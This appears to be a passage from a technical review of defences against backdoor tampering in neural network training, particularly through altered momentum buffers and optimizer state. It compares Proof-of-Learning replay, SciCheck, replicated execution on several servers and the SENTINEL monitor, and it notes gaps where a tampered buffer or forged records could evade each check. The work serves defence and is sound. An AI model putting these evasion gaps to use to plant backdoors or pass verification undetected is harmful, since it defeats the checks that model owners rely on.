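Someone who receives a checkpoint can delete the optimizer state and resume training with an empty one. This removes any planted vector, however small, and any change to s or to AdaGrad's permanent sum. Restarting without the state disrupts training, but the disruption was small in the experiments described earlier.

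The owner can reduce that disruption by refilling the state. With the weights frozen, the software computes gradients on trusted data and adds them to the empty buffer. At μ = 0.9, the buffer reaches 99% of its settled size after 44 steps of computation. Adam's s would then be estimated from only 44 batches and be noisier than usual, though the restarted step counter would correct its overall scale.

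The owner should also take the learning rate and momentum coefficient from their own code. PyTorch restores these settings when it loads the optimizer state, so clearing only the buffer would leave altered settings in place.

Discarding the state fully works only before the first update. At μ = 0.9, clearing the buffer seven steps after the restart would stop only about half of the planted edit, and clearing it after 44 steps would stop almost none. The owner would then have to search the weights for a backdoor, or resume from the weights saved before the restart with an empty state. Keeping the old checkpoint makes the second option possible and preserves the altered buffer as evidence.

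### Replaying parts of a training run

Another approach is to check whether the recorded training steps lead from one checkpoint to the next. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) explains that repeating the whole run is impractical because it would take as much compute as the original training and hardware noise would make the two runs diverge. Verifiers therefore replay only selected segments. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) uses a hash tree, which combines the hashes of many files into one, to fix the checkpoints in advance. The verifier then chooses which transitions between them to recompute.

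The best-known version is *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021). The trainer saves the weights at regular intervals and records which examples each batch contained, hashes of those examples, and the training settings. The verifier loads some of the saved weights, repeats the steps that follow, and accepts the result if it is close enough to the next saved weights. To save work, the verifier checks only the largest updates in each epoch.

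Their experiments show why the segments have to be short. For a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, they measured the error of a replay relative to the distance between two independently trained models. The error was 0.001 when they replayed one step at a time, but 0.955 when they replayed the entire run, even with the same starting weights and batches. Settings that force the hardware to compute more repeatably reduced the full-run error to 0.569, but slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point.

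The record that Jia, Yaghini and colleagues describe doesn't include the momentum buffer. They treat the next weights as depending only on the current weights and settings, apart from noise. With momentum, the next weights also depend on the buffer. In the one-weight example from the first section, the weight is 4.86 after three steps and 2.27 after the fourth. A verifier who starts from 4.86 with an empty buffer gets 4.37 and would wrongly reject an honest run.

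A record of a run with momentum therefore has to include the buffer. But if someone altered the buffer before the trainer recorded it, the replay starts from the altered buffer and reproduces the tampered run, so the verifier finds no discrepancy even after replaying every segment. To catch the change, the verifier also has to check that each segment starts with the same buffer the previous segment ended with.

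In *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026), the trainer records the weights and optimizer state at the start of each training segment, but only the weights at its end. At the end of each epoch, the trainer publishes one hash covering all of these records, so altering a stored state later would cause a mismatch. The hash would not reveal an alteration made between two segments, before the trainer records the state. Nguyen and colleagues suggest, as future work, checking that each segment's final weights match the starting weights of the next. Extending that check to the optimizer state would catch such an alteration.

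In tests on three kinds of small network with 100,000 to 500,000 weights, the verifier replayed ten 50-step segments from each run. The system rejected every run in which the trainer had flipped the signs of gradients or corrupted the training labels. It also rejected 4.4% of honest runs of the image classifier, but no honest runs of the other two networks.

Detection is much less likely when the tampering is brief. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if only one segment were tampered with, the verifier would have a 1.5% to 12% chance of drawing it. They mention planting a backdoor as a reason for such tampering. Replaying the ten segments took less than 1.5 seconds, but the full verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as training the model again, mostly because the verifier trains a reference model.

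Hardware noise again limits how precise the check can be. For the image classifier, the allowed error ranged from 5% to 84% of the distance the weights had moved during the segment. At the upper end, a moderate change to the weights caused by a tampered buffer could go unnoticed even if the verifier knew the correct starting state.

The system also records statistics at every step, such as the lengths of the gradient and the weight change. A state-only attack would initially leave the gradients normal but make the weight changes larger or smaller than usual. Comparing the two might expose it, but Nguyen and colleagues did not test this kind of attack.

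Proof-of-learning has the more general weakness that its records can be forged. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) produced false records that passed verification, using a fraction of the computation that training takes. They exploited the verifier's tolerance for noise and the fact that it checks only some of the updates. They conclude that a provably robust version cannot be built without a better understanding of how neural networks train. Nguyen and colleagues chose their segments at random, but did not test their system against records forged to pass a replay.

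### Repeating the training on several servers

Replaying the training requires a record from the trainer, but a customer who rents computing power may not trust the company that keeps it. Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, have other companies repeat some of the work instead. One server trains the model in stretches of, say, 2,000 steps and returns the weights after each. For some stretches, the customer sends the same starting weights and instructions to several other servers and compares the resulting models.

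The method assumes that the malicious servers don't cooperate and that each uses a different backdoor. Honest models should then resemble one another, while backdoored models should differ from them and from each other. The customer measures the distance between every pair of models by comparing how their outputs change when parts of reference images are hidden. The most tightly grouped distances should belong to pairs of honest models. The customer then uses a statistical test to check whether the main server's model fits this group.

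In the main experiments, half of the 16 servers were malicious, and together they used eight different attacks. Across 15 settings, the method judged 239 of 240 servers correctly (99.6%) and wrongly flagged one honest server. It also judged all five servers correctly when they fine-tuned a language model to sort news articles.

The method tolerates some non-determinism, since honest servers with different random seeds still returned similar models after five epochs. But its accuracy fell to 74.0% when the stretch of training began from random weights, and a tenfold increase in the learning rate also made honest models hard to tell apart. Jia, Wyllie and colleagues consider the weakness at the start of training less serious because later training is likely to erase a backdoor planted that early.

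The extra computation depends on how many stretches the customer repeats and on how many servers. In the CIFAR-10 example, the run has 45 stretches, so repeating one of them on 15 additional servers adds a third of the original training computation and gives only a 1 in 45 chance of catching an attacker who tampers during a single stretch. Using fewer servers takes less computation, but the standard test needs about six honest ones. With only three servers, the customer can send each of them the same job several times, which worked in an experiment where one of the three was malicious.

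The method compares weights, and its description doesn't mention passing the optimizer state between servers. If the main server altered its momentum buffer at the start of a repeated stretch, the other servers would not have the altered buffer. The resulting backdoor should show up as a difference between the models, provided it lasted until the end of the stretch. At μ = 0.9, the altered buffer's push on the weights would be complete within the first 40 or so of the 2,000 steps.

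The comparison checks only what each server did in one stretch. It would not reveal tampering in an earlier stretch, because every server would start from weights that already contained the backdoor. Jia, Wyllie and colleagues tested this situation, and the method correctly cleared the honest servers. The comparison would also miss the tampering if a customer sent all the servers a checkpoint with the same tampered buffer, because they would all add the same backdoor and their models would match.

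### Monitoring the signals between machines

*SENTINEL* checks training as it happens, without repeating any of the computation. It is designed for pipeline parallelism, the setup that Ersoy and colleagues attacked. Trusted machines between the stages keep running averages of the outputs and gradients that pass through them. They use four measures of how far each new output or gradient is from the average, and set the alarm thresholds based on recent normal variation. A worker that exceeds a threshold five times is removed, unless it has behaved normally for long enough in between.

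In the main experiments, 128 workers trained a language model with 600 million weights, and a quarter of the workers at each stage were malicious. When malicious workers sent zeros instead of their outputs, the loss on held-out text was 11.76 without monitoring and 3.81 with it, compared with 3.82 with no attack. The monitor detected none of the workers that flipped the signs of some or all of their gradient values, but these attacks raised the loss only to between 3.89 and 3.99.

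That may be acceptable for stopping attackers from disrupting training, which is the system's purpose. It is less reassuring about backdoors, which *SENTINEL* lists among the remaining threats.

The monitor doesn't examine the optimizer state, which stays on each worker. It could detect a tampered buffer only through changes in the altered layers' outputs. Its running average of those outputs uses a factor of 0.9, so it adapts as quickly as a momentum buffer at μ = 0.9 and would partly follow a shift spread over a few dozen steps. The monitor's running averages are also stored and affect what happens after a restart, so a hash of the checkpoint would have to cover them too.
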